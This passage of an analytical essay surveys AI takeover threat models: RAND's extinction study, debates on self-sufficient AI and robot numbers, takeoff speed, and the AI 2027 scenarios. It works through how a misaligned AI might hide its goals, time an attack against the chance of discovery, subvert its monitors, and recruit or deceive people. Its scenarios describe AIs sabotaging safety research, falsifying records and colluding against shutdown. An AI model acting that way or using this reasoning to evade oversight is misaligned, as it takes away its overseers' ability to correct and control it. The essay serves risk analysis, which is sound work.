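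The remaining possibility is a technology that makes both workers and ordinary robots unnecessary, such as the microscopic machines in Yudkowsky's scenario. These would suit an attacker well because they could multiply quickly, out of sight and without human help. According to the same essay, many people consider both superintelligence and nanotechnology unlikely, and the combination less likely still. If they are right, an AI that wanted to outlive humanity would probably have to build its robots where people might see them.

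### RAND's study of extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025), the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could succeed if it tried.

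The team first considered nuclear war. Nine countries together have more than 12,000 warheads. The team thought that even if an AI launched them all, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. People are too dispersed for the warheads to hit everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

Engineered diseases worried the RAND team more. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the population. The team thought a combination of pathogens could kill almost everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The report, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes at length, doesn't rule out extinction by this route but leaves open whether it is likely.

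The third route was deliberate global warming. Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the planet uninhabitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat but says it is unclear how AI would help bring it about. An attacker could also combine methods, such as using nuclear weapons against places that a disease had spared.

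Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI could cause extinction by any of these routes only if it had extinction as an objective, controlled key physical systems, could persuade or deceive people so that they helped it and didn't discover it, and could keep running without human maintainers. The first condition may be easier to meet than it sounds, because an AI could want people dead merely to stop them from building the rival that Yudkowsky describes. Running without maintainers is much harder. Vermeer's team expects that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI depends on today "would almost certainly shut down", and the AI would stop before it reached the survivors.

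The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that people who seize power seldom do it by killing all their subjects. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 per cent of the country's 9 million inhabitants. Once an AI had control, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else, including causing human extinction. The group also objected that RAND considered only three methods of causing extinction, when a far more intelligent AI might find others.

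The reply is right that causing human extinction is much harder than taking control, so RAND's findings offer little reassurance about control. But the bombing of Rotterdam is a poor guide to how little force a takeover requires. German troops were already fighting inside the country, and the Dutch surrendered because Germany could plainly bomb other cities too. An AI would need to make a comparable threat, using its own machines or somebody else's army.

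### Self-sufficient AI

RAND's requirement that an AI keep going without maintainers is close to a milestone that Ajeya Cotra proposed in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The definition covers the AIs together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots. At first the AIs might run more copies by writing more efficient software. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, etch the chips and build new data centres, while repairing everything they already had.

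Ability alone doesn't make an AI self-sufficient. It might know how to run a power station, but if people still did the maintenance and there were few robots, the power would fail soon after the people died. Cotra doesn't expect this gap between what AI can do and what it is used for to last. She thinks companies will rush to automate their own supply chains, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks will delay them by more than a couple of years.

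In another post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides progress towards full automation into three stages by asking what would happen to an industry if all its human workers left. Farming today would produce nothing, because tractors don't plough fields by themselves. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines alone could barely keep producing something. It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would slow it down more than removing the people. It reaches "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left, as is already the case in chess, where a human partner makes a computer play worse.

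Cotra applies the three thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, chip factories, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI. She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy, with parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. From that point, she expects progress in AI production to depend mainly on building enough robots and putting AI in enough places. Barely self-sufficient AI would correspond roughly to adequacy in production. Even if she is right about research, the production milestones could come much later, because robots can't be copied by the million in a data centre the way programs can.

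### How long until AI doesn't need people?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. In 2026 she debated this with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Cotra and Lee agree in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* that the number and abilities of humanoid robots will be important evidence, but they differ on what they expect it to show.

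Lee's pessimism comes from reporting on robots that worked but spread slowly. Six years earlier he had visited Starship, which makes small wheeled robots for food delivery, and had written that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's self-driving taxis work too, and Lee expects them to take years to reach most places. He thinks that once a humanoid robot has all the necessary abilities, it would take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

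These examples show that a working machine isn't enough for rapid deployment, but they may exaggerate the delay. Lee says he doesn't know exactly why Starship didn't grow faster, but he suspects that delivering lunch wasn't very profitable. Companies that expected to earn far more from automated chip factories would have a stronger reason to overcome the same difficulties.

#### Hands

Lee doubts that today's robots have good enough bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick up an object without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing. Clara Collier, the magazine editor who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that we may not even have sensors that can record the signals a robot would need to learn human dexterity. But robots may not have to copy the hand exactly. Self-driving cars use radar and lasers to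 make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes, and a robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared ones.

Cotra thinks robots' inadequate brains are the larger problem. If so, better AI could suddenly make existing robots useful, since factories already produce them by the thousand. Lee himself suggests that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs, so poor hands might delay self-sufficiency without preventing it.

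#### Repair

Lee's argument about repair is stronger. A human body can work for decades and heals many of its own injuries. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. If the motor in its elbow wears out every week, the robot isn't worth using, however good its software is. Lee thinks that most employers will prefer simpler machines that do 95 to 99 per cent of a job, with a person to carry boxes and fix breakdowns, so people and robots would depend on each other for a long time.

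Cotra asks whether we should extrapolate if production of good humanoid robots starts to double every year. Lee agrees that manufacturing costs fall quite predictably once growth has begun, but he thinks reliability is harder to forecast. Ten years ago Waymo's software already handled 99 per cent of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

#### Tacit knowledge

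Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing but leaving behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. An AI that had killed those people would face the same problem.

Cotra answers that companies may train AI on these tasks before any conflict begins, because automating them would be profitable. Cotra adds that a sufficiently capable AI might learn as people do, by reading the manual, doing the job badly and improving through trial and error. Lee questions whether automation would be profitable, since a chip factory might not run much faster without its staff. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more factories, because AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee agrees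 that this would be profitable, and suspects that the difficulty of moving expertise out of Taiwan is holding back new factories. If he is right, companies have a good reason to give AI the knowledge for which it now depends on people.

#### The number of people still needed

Cotra also asks how many people an AI civilisation would need if they could be quite unskilled. An AI might watch through cameras on workers' heads and direct them through earpieces, so that they supplied only manual labour. Lee thinks such a society would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra thinks a few thousand people could plausibly fill the gaps left by millions of robots. Lee first suggests tens of millions of people, then says he doesn't know whether the figure is in the millions or the hundreds of millions. He gives higher numbers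 because the work is spread across a great many mines, forests and telephone poles, and if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

The number of people AIs still depend on may tell us more about who would win a contest over control than the date when AIs become completely self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people. An AI would have to control whole countries to command that many. If it needed only a thousand, it could perhaps coerce them or find willing defectors. Cotra would like researchers to map every step of AI production, count the people each step requires and track the total over time.

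### How many robots are there?

About 5 million industrial robots were working in factories worldwide in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year. ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026) reports that 354,000 of these were in China and 38,400 in the United States. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7 per cent a year. Most factory robots weld, lift or assemble in one place, and people maintain them.

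Humanoid robots are far fewer, but their numbers are growing much faster. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 shipments in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 and expects over 50,000 for the whole year (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026). Chinese industry figures are higher. One alliance credits Chinese companies alone with over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026), and the head of an industry body puts the country's total above 40,000 (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026).

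Definitions may explain part of the difference. Unitree, the second-largest maker, complains that its rival Agibot counts robots on wheels as humanoids, according to *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). The same article cites Counterpoint's breakdown, in which about a third of the robots entertain people, 27 per cent collect data or serve research, 12.8 per cent work in manufacturing and 4.9 per cent work in logistics. Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, assigns more than 70 per cent to "industrial and commercial" uses. Both figures could be right if "commercial" includes guiding visitors around a shopping centre. Either way, shipments don't show that robots have replaced workers.

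Some arithmetic shows why Cotra and Lee can disagree about the same trend. If factories made 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled their output every year, they would make about 51 million in 2036 and about 100 million over the whole period, the lower end of Lee's range. But if each robot broke down beyond repair after a week, only about a million would be working at any time in 2036. Growth may also be slower. Smart Analytics Global expects around 60,000 shipments in 2026 and half a million by 2030. If output kept growing at that rate, about 70 per cent a year, the total by the end of 2036 would be just under 30 million.

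Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. That rise has begun, though from a very low base. We would learn more from the share of robots that do useful work for months without help from a technician.

Whoever owns these robots may not always control them. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) finds that robots, including drones and self-driving vehicles, far outnumber the civilian and military employees of the US federal government. It warns that a single software update could put millions of robots under the control of an enemy, such as a foreign state or a rogue AI. A weakness common to many robots could let an attacker take over all of them at once. The paper recommends designing robots for safety from the start, favouring specialised machines over general ones and banning the riskiest combinations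 of abilities. Specialised robots would also be less useful to an AI that needed to replace many kinds of worker, so favouring them could delay its self-sufficiency.

### People as an AI's hands

An AI without robots could still get people to act for it, most simply by paying them. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI might steal from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people for whatever physical tasks it needed. It could divide a project so that one contractor leased a building, another installed computers and a third arranged deliveries, and each would see only an ordinary job. Never meeting their employer might not make them suspicious, since most people never meet the owners of the company they work for.

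An AI could do only so much with hired help, because police can trace money, workers talk, and a project that employs thousands attracts attention from tax offices, neighbours and journalists. Hiring an army is also much harder than renting a warehouse. Paying people could therefore help an AI survive shutdown, but an AI with only hired help probably couldn't win a war against a government that knew what was happening.

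Deception could give an AI more force with less effort. RAND's extinction report considers how an AI might cause nuclear war by misleading the people who decide on a launch. The AI might spread messages that convinced leaders an enemy was about to attack, or falsify the technical data officers rely on. The officers would keep complete control of the weapons and still use them as the AI intended. Human custody of weapons protects people only if those in charge can check the facts in ways the AI can't manipulate.

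An AI could also find allies who knowingly helped it for their own reasons, as the Tlaxcalans helped Cortés fight the Aztecs. A president might let it plan a war, or a party might use it to win an election, believing they would remain in charge. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure* describes an AI ruling through a secret adviser to a dictator in one country and an elected puppet in another. It argues that an AI would be unlikely to manage this everywhere at once, because governments work so differently. A government that discovered that an AI secretly ruled its neighbour would have its own armed forces, so an AI backed by one country might face a long conflict with the rest.

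An AI's human allies can also change their minds. A general who helps it to power may refuse the next order, and technicians who learn that it plans to replace them have a strong reason to sabotage the robots. An AI that depends on people has to keep enough of them loyal, frightened or ignorant for as long as it needs their work.

### Armies without soldiers

Soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991 hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power, but the special forces they had chosen to storm the Russian parliament didn't attack, and the coup collapsed within days. An army of robots would lack this check unless somebody had built one in, and even then it wouldn't work if the attacker controlled the software that performed it.

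Automation has so far replaced only part of what soldiers do. A drone that can find its own target still needs people to build it, charge it, arm it and take it to the front. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who study global catastrophic risks, consider swarms of autonomous weapons and the use of AI around nuclear weapons the two main ways military AI could contribute to a global catastrophe. They also discuss what might prevent or discourage states from using such swarms. Nuclear forces would probably be harder for an AI to get into than most, because the people who run them are cautious about new technology and afraid of being hacked.

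Cotra expects these human roles to eventually disappear. She thinks that by the time AI reaches supremacy in production, every country will depend on armed forces that run without soldiers, and seizing control of the world would be "trivial" for any AI systems that wanted it. At that stage, people would be worse than useless at any physical task with a measurable result, including fighting.

Her conclusion is persuasive if most of the military AIs share a goal or would cooperate against people. If they had different goals, or if some were reliably loyal, a takeover would mean a war between machines and might be far from trivial. People would still have little influence on that war once it began. Competition makes it hard to avoid depending on military AIs, because a country that kept human soldiers in every role might lose to one that didn't.

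An AI might also seize military and civilian machines that it was never meant to control. RAND ran a two-hour exercise four times to test how officials might respond. Participants played members of the US National Security Council facing a huge cyberattack. In the second half, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide, including those that ran robots, drones, water and power. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted a plan to find, track and shut down compromised machines, and thought that the United States had neither the plan nor the means to carry it out. The scenario assumed that the agents had already spread widely, so the exercise doesn't show how likely that is. It does suggest that owning most of the world's machines would be of limited help to a government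 that couldn't tell which ones it still controlled.

### Advantages that depend on human labour

People can now refuse to do the work that keeps AI running. They would have to know they had a reason to refuse and agree to act together, and refusing would also hurt people, because the grid that supplies data centres also supplies hospitals and water pumps. Switching off data centres raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Still, an AI that needs tens of millions of workers can't ignore what they think. If it needed only a few thousand, it could ignore them if it had enough guards, and workers couldn't bargain with a self-sufficient AI by withholding their labour.

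The same dependence on people makes sudden extermination unattractive to an AI that wants to survive. It would have to rule people or live alongside them while it builds replacements, which leaves time for someone to resist. Humans could still lose control suddenly, because an AI could seize weapons and communications quickly and leave everyone at their jobs.

An AI that had to build its own robots and chip factories would also find it hard to keep them secret. But humans would lose this protection if companies automated mines, power stations and chip factories for profit, because a misaligned AI would then not need to build anything in secret. It could behave well until the work was finished, and the growth of a robotic economy would look like ordinary business.

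People may lose practical skills at the same time. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues warn that if robots had taken over repair work before an attack, too few trained people might be left to restore essential services. A country could keep the legal right to switch off its robots but have too few electricians to manage without them.

Even after automation, humans would keep the advantage of being able to live without electricity, which computers need constantly. But today's farms and transport couldn't feed 8 billion people without it. A fully self-sufficient AI would still need to defend its power lines and data centres, but it would have machines to do so.

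## How does takeoff speed change the answer?

Takeoff speed determines how long the intermediate period lasts. During that period, an AI might attack and fail, and people could learn from the failure, strengthen their defences and put other AIs to work on their side, all of which takes time.

Suppose an AI's capability has to double four times, making it sixteen times as capable, for it to go from a slim chance of defeating people to near certainty. That would take 28 months if its capability doubled every seven months, or four weeks if it doubled every week. After a failed attack, a government might need a few weeks to work out what had happened, a year to pass a law and several years to build a factory. It could investigate and legislate within 28 months, but it might not finish investigating within four weeks.

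A fast takeoff would matter much less if everything else sped up with it. If AI let investigators, legislators and builders work thirty times as fast, they could do 28 months of today's work in four weeks. Takeoff speed therefore affects people's chances of contesting control mainly through activities that don't keep pace, such as winning a vote, testing a vaccine on patients or pouring concrete.

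### When would a hidden AI attack?

An AI that hides its goals has to weigh the better odds it gains by waiting against the risk that people discover it first. The following model is a made-up illustration and not a result from the literature, but it shows how the pace of progress changes that choice. Suppose that an AI attacking at time t would win with probability

W(t) = 1 − e^(−gt)

Its chance starts at zero and rises towards certainty, and it rises faster if g is larger. Until the AI attacks, people may discover it or replace it with a newer system at a constant rate h, and if they do, it gets nothing. The chance that it is still running in secret at time t is e^(−ht). If it plans to attack at time t, its overall chance of success is the product of these two probabilities:

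S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − e^(−gt)) = e^(−ht) − e^(−(g+h)t)

S(t) is greatest when its rate of change is zero, which happens when

(g + h) × e^(−(g+h)t) = h × e^(−ht), and so e^(−gt) = h/(g + h)

At that moment the AI's chance of winning is g/(g + h). Until then, waiting improves its odds enough to justify the risk of discovery, but afterwards the risk outweighs the improvement. In the table, h is 0.1 per month, so people would take ten months on average to discover or replace an AI that never attacked. The percentages are rounded.

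| Growth rate g | Month of attack | Chance of winning when it attacks | People discover or replace it first | It attacks and loses | It attacks and wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9h | 2.6 | 90% | 23% | 8% | 70% |
| h | 6.9 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| h/4 | 8.9 | 20% | 59% | 33% | 8% |

When progress is slower, the AI waits longer but still attacks with worse odds. People are more likely to discover or replace it before it attacks, and more likely to survive if it does. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI waits until its chance of winning reaches 99.9999 per cent. In this model, waiting that long would make sense only if g were about a million times h, and people would then have almost no chance of catching or replacing the AI before it was ready.

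The model assumes that people stop the AI once they discover it. If the AI can instead notice that it has been found out and attack before anyone switches it off, it loses nothing by waiting, so it attacks only when people discover it. Averaging W(t) over all possible discovery times then gives it an overall chance of success of g/(g + h), so the 70, 25 and 8 per cent in the table become 90, 50 and 20 per cent. Discovering a hostile AI helps much more if people can cut it off before it reacts.

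Several other simplifications matter. In the model, the AI's chance of winning always rises. In reality, people's defences might improve faster than the AI does, and an AI that expected its chances to fall soon would have a reason to attack early. The rate of discovery is constant, although an AI might learn to hide better or people might build better tools for finding it. The AI also knows both rates exactly, faces no other AIs and cares only about complete victory. An AI that could get some of what it wanted peacefully would need better odds before it attacked.

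Faster progress could also raise h, because developers would replace each AI system sooner. If g and h both doubled, the AI would attack in half the time, but none of the percentages in the table would change. A fast takeoff favours the AI in this model only if the AI's strength grows faster than people's ability to find and replace it.

### Gradual progress and sudden defeat

Yudkowsky expects little or no intermediate period. He accepts that every powerful technology has slightly weaker predecessors, but he doubts that they show people what is coming. The first nuclear reactor produced no useful power an hour before it sustained a chain reaction, even though it was very nearly able to sustain one. He thinks concealment has a similar threshold. An AI that could hide only 95 per cent of what it was doing would avoid starting anything suspicious, because people would notice the rest, but it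 would act once it was sure it could hide everything. Its behaviour might therefore change overnight even if its ability to hide improved smoothly.

Christiano is known for expecting a slow takeoff, but in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) he says there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for people to resist. He expects AI to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition within years, and sees a real chance that this would take only months. He also doubts that keeping AI away from weapons would delay a catastrophe much, because AI may go from working only in research to controlling armed robots everywhere in less than a year.

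But Christiano thinks it very unlikely that the first serious failure would involve an AI able to overpower everyone with nanotechnology. Before such an AI existed, he expects, slightly weaker ones would either have killed people in more mundane ways or have greatly advanced human science. He also doubts that an AI could hide how capable it was, because developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and that training would weed out any system that held back. Well-behaved AIs could also make the world harder to take over, partly by using up opportunities that a misaligned AI would need to grow explosively.

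This makes it less likely that an AI's abilities would take developers by surprise, but it doesn't show that they would know its goals. A misaligned AI could do its best work on every task and still be waiting for a chance to seize power. Christiano's argument also depends on people using the warning they get. In 2019 he thought humanity was as likely as not to meet such a challenge, and the response to COVID-19 made him less confident.

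A takeoff can also be both smooth and short. Tom Davidson's economic model, which underlies the Open Philanthropy report, has no sudden jumps. Yet it predicts only about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs and AI that can do them all, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. People would have time to notice what was happening, but perhaps not to rebuild much of the world's infrastructure.

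### Could one AI pull ahead in a slower takeoff?

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that slow progress might not protect people, because a single AI could still get far ahead of the rest. He supposed that AI would transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times as fast, and gave at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI or AI project would become able to take over the world.

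The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo thought that several times in the last 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. No country ever gained a 30-year lead, because its rivals copied or stole its inventions. But if technology advanced 10 times as fast, a 3-year lead should be equally decisive, and at 100 times as fast, a lead of about 4 months should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, since they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

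Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 300 secret ideas and everyone else together discovers 100 a year, so the project is three years ahead. If progress outside the project becomes ten times as fast, its lead shrinks to less than four months. The lead it needs to win also shrinks to a tenth, so the speed-up hasn't brought it any closer to winning.

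The project could keep its lead, measured in time, if it produced much of the progress itself and kept its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano has agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that a company could gain control of its government without fighting it, through lobbying and activism backed by better technology, perhaps after the company's own AIs had taken control of the company.

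An AI with a smaller lead might still be extremely dangerous. The researcher Kaj Sotala has argued that an AI could cause a catastrophe with what he calls a major strategic advantage, enough to do enormous damage to human society but not enough to dominate the world. In a slower takeoff, AIs would spend longer at that intermediate level of power.

### Nine months to superintelligence

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and several others published AI 2027, a month-by-month story about how a takeoff might go. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each AI it builds to develop the next. In March 2027 it has an AI that can program as well as the best human. In September, 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 do research at about 50 times human speed. By December the company has an AI that is much better than the best humans at every kind of intellectual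 work.

In the scenario AI 2027, an AI called Agent-4 is misaligned, and its developer, OpenBrain, discovers evidence of this by testing it with an earlier AI. Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when random noise disturbs its internal workings, which suggests that it has been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, which goes on to design a successor loyal to itself. December, three months after the discovery, is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control.

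The takeover comes much later. In December 2027 the successor, Agent-5, could perhaps stage a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it tries to gain their trust. In 2029 the leading American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, persuade their governments to replace them with a shared successor called Consensus-1, which secretly serves the AIs' goals. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that infect almost everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors.

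The long wait makes sense in the model above. Once Agent-5 has subverted the systems that monitor it, h is close to zero, so the AI loses little by waiting until it is almost certain to win. A long delay before an attack helps people only if they know they need to prepare. They gain nothing from the two and a half years between December 2027 and the attack, because they believe the AI is on their side.

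The scenario is a story, not a forecast of dates. Kokotajlo (2025) says in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that its authors don't think things will go quite that fast. The scenario is useful because each step is specific enough to dispute.

### Would defence speed up too?

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote the essay Kokotajlo was answering. He objects that in AI 2027 the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the story includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can surely put air filters and sensors in people's buildings.

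#### Biology

Buterin estimates that better air filtration, ventilation and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four. Devices that told people within hours that they were infected would cut it by another factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold. In a population without immunity, one measles patient is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 people, so an 18-fold reduction would bring that number to one or below and an outbreak would stop growing. At the lower end of Buterin's range, a tenfold reduction, measles would still spread among people with no immunity.

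He adds that sensors could detect a disease that spread without symptoms by sequencing the genes of unknown viruses in the air. People might still suffer terribly in a biological war with an AI. But even imperfect defences could deter an AI that already had a strong position, because it might not risk that position on an attack that would probably fail at least partly.

#### Computer security

Buterin expects defenders to win in the end in computer security, though many experts think attackers will always find a way in. An attacker who had the only superhuman tool for finding bugs would find a great many. If software developers had similar tools, they could find the same bugs before releasing a program, leaving an attacker nothing to exploit. He concedes that bugs will persist in software where security matters less, and where people can't say precisely what they want a program to do. He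 adds that if a hundred million superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code, we should doubt that superintelligence was as powerful as the scenario assumes.

#### Persuasion

Buterin proposes that people run AI systems on their own devices to warn them about manipulation. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an AI that was only slightly less capable. A Taiwanese app already scans messages on users' phones for scams and rumours. Not everyone would need such help in time, because politicians, civil servants and programmers at a few companies would make most of the important decisions.

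#### Who builds the defences?

Kokotajlo agrees that real events would probably be messier than the clean victory in AI 2027, and says he can imagine something more like a war. He doubts that people would win it, because an unhackable French power grid would not stop a robot army built by the combined industries of the United States and China.

His main answer is that misaligned AIs would build the defences. In his scenario, the leading companies have bought, merged with or defeated their competitors by 2028, so almost all new technology comes from misaligned systems. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, makes the same point in the discussion of Buterin's essay. If a wearable vaccine printer were the one thing that could stop a takeover, the AIs could fail to invent it or could produce a bad one.

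Davidson replies that people might notice. Employees could ask the AI for its 50 most promising ideas for defence and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts thought of something excellent that the AI had left out, the company would have evidence that the AI was holding back. Kokotajlo thinks the evidence would never be clear enough. An AI could fund many defensive projects for show while neglecting the few that threatened its plans, and the employees would disagree about whether this was sabotage or just a different judgement. Davidson concedes that a company probably wouldn't go to the trouble of comparing the AI's ideas with the experts'.

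Yudkowsky points out that defensive uses of AI don't appear automatically even when progress is gradual. Some people have developed delusions while talking to chatbots, and he asks why nobody had already built an AI that could talk them out of it. One could answer that such an AI would have earned little money, and that a threat to everyone's life would attract more effort. But this answer depends on how people respond to danger rather than on technology, and in the AI 2027 scenario, the committee has good reason to be afraid and still votes to carry on.

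Much of this disagreement depends on takeoff speed. Kokotajlo fears that defenders couldn't overcome a six-month lead, because the more capable AI could think of an attack they hadn't foreseen. Davidson thinks six months would hardly matter, since an AI would need years to build the factories and robots for a takeover. Buterin says his arguments become stronger if superhuman AI arrives later than 2027. He has shown that defence could improve very quickly along with attack, but better defence helps people only if they control some of the AIs that improve it.

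### Would other AIs take people's side?

A slower takeoff makes it more likely that several developers will have AIs of similar ability. Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader throughout the takeoff and at least one of them had an AI that did what people wanted. He expects that none of them would have such an AI, because making an AI trustworthy would probably set a company back by more than three months. Davidson thinks that one company with such an AI could make a large difference even if it lagged behind, and takes this as a reason not to merge all AI development into a single project.

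Having more companies helps less if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three companies has a 30 per cent chance of building an aligned AI. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If the same flaw in the usual training methods affects them all, they succeed or fail together and the probability stays at 30 per cent. Demski expects something closer to the second case. He says even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

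Misaligned AIs might have different goals from one another. Lukas Finnveden, who has also written about AI takeover, thinks that if they were far more intelligent than people, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and share the gains. Davidson sees no reason why they would deal only with each other and not with people. He argues that a single AI that sided with people could expose the rest, and that the AIs would have little reason to trust one another's promises. Finnveden accepts that an AI could expose the others but doubts people could rely on this, because the AIs might accuse each other and people might be unable to tell which was lying.

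*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a scenario written with Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, describes a race in which two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain. One of them has an AI, Elara-3, that turns out to be aligned. After a leaked memo warns that OpenBrain's AI, Agent-4, may be misaligned, the government has the two AIs test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is hostile. But Agent-4 is more capable, and it has altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human scientists can't be sure which to believe. The president has Agent-4 shut down anyway, judging that it is more likely than not to be misaligned.

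By then copies of Agent-4 have escaped and allied with the leading Chinese AI. The two AIs gain influence over weapons in several countries but put their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent. They expect that chance to fall, because the United States has more computers and will soon make Elara-3 far more capable than they are. They try to provoke a war between the great powers, and when the United States declines to escalate, they seek a settlement.

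Here the aligned AI doesn't have to defeat the others. It improves faster than they do, so they have no reason to wait and must either attack with poor odds or bargain. The story makes this outcome easier to reach by assuming that alignment is slightly easier than in AI 2027 and that the American government acts more competently. It shows how a close race between companies could save people from a takeover, but the same race leads those companies to release unsafe systems and neglect the warning signs.

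Governments could try to keep AIs somewhat independent of each other. Finnveden suggests that armed forces might buy AI from several companies, so that no single system controlled every unit. He still worries that the systems would collude, and thinks that preventing this would become extremely hard as they grew more capable. Using several suppliers would protect much better against a flaw in one company's AI than against a flaw that all the AIs shared.

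### How fast is AI improving?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes a widely cited measure of the pace of AI. It estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. When Buterin wrote in July 2025, this length had been doubling roughly every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gave 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires success on 80 per cent of attempts.

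The difference between these rates is large enough to matter. Going from 16-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work, would take a little over three doublings. That would be 23 months at the older rate, 13 months at a doubling every four months, and 10 months at the fastest rate. But METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and the best models reached that limit in the first half of 2026, so it is now harder to tell whether the trend is speeding up.

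Even a perfect measure of this kind would reveal little about the capability gap. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that can complete a month of programming may be no better at running a factory or deceiving an intelligence agency. The doubling time also describes only the years before any takeoff. Progress after that would depend on how strongly AI speeds up its own development.

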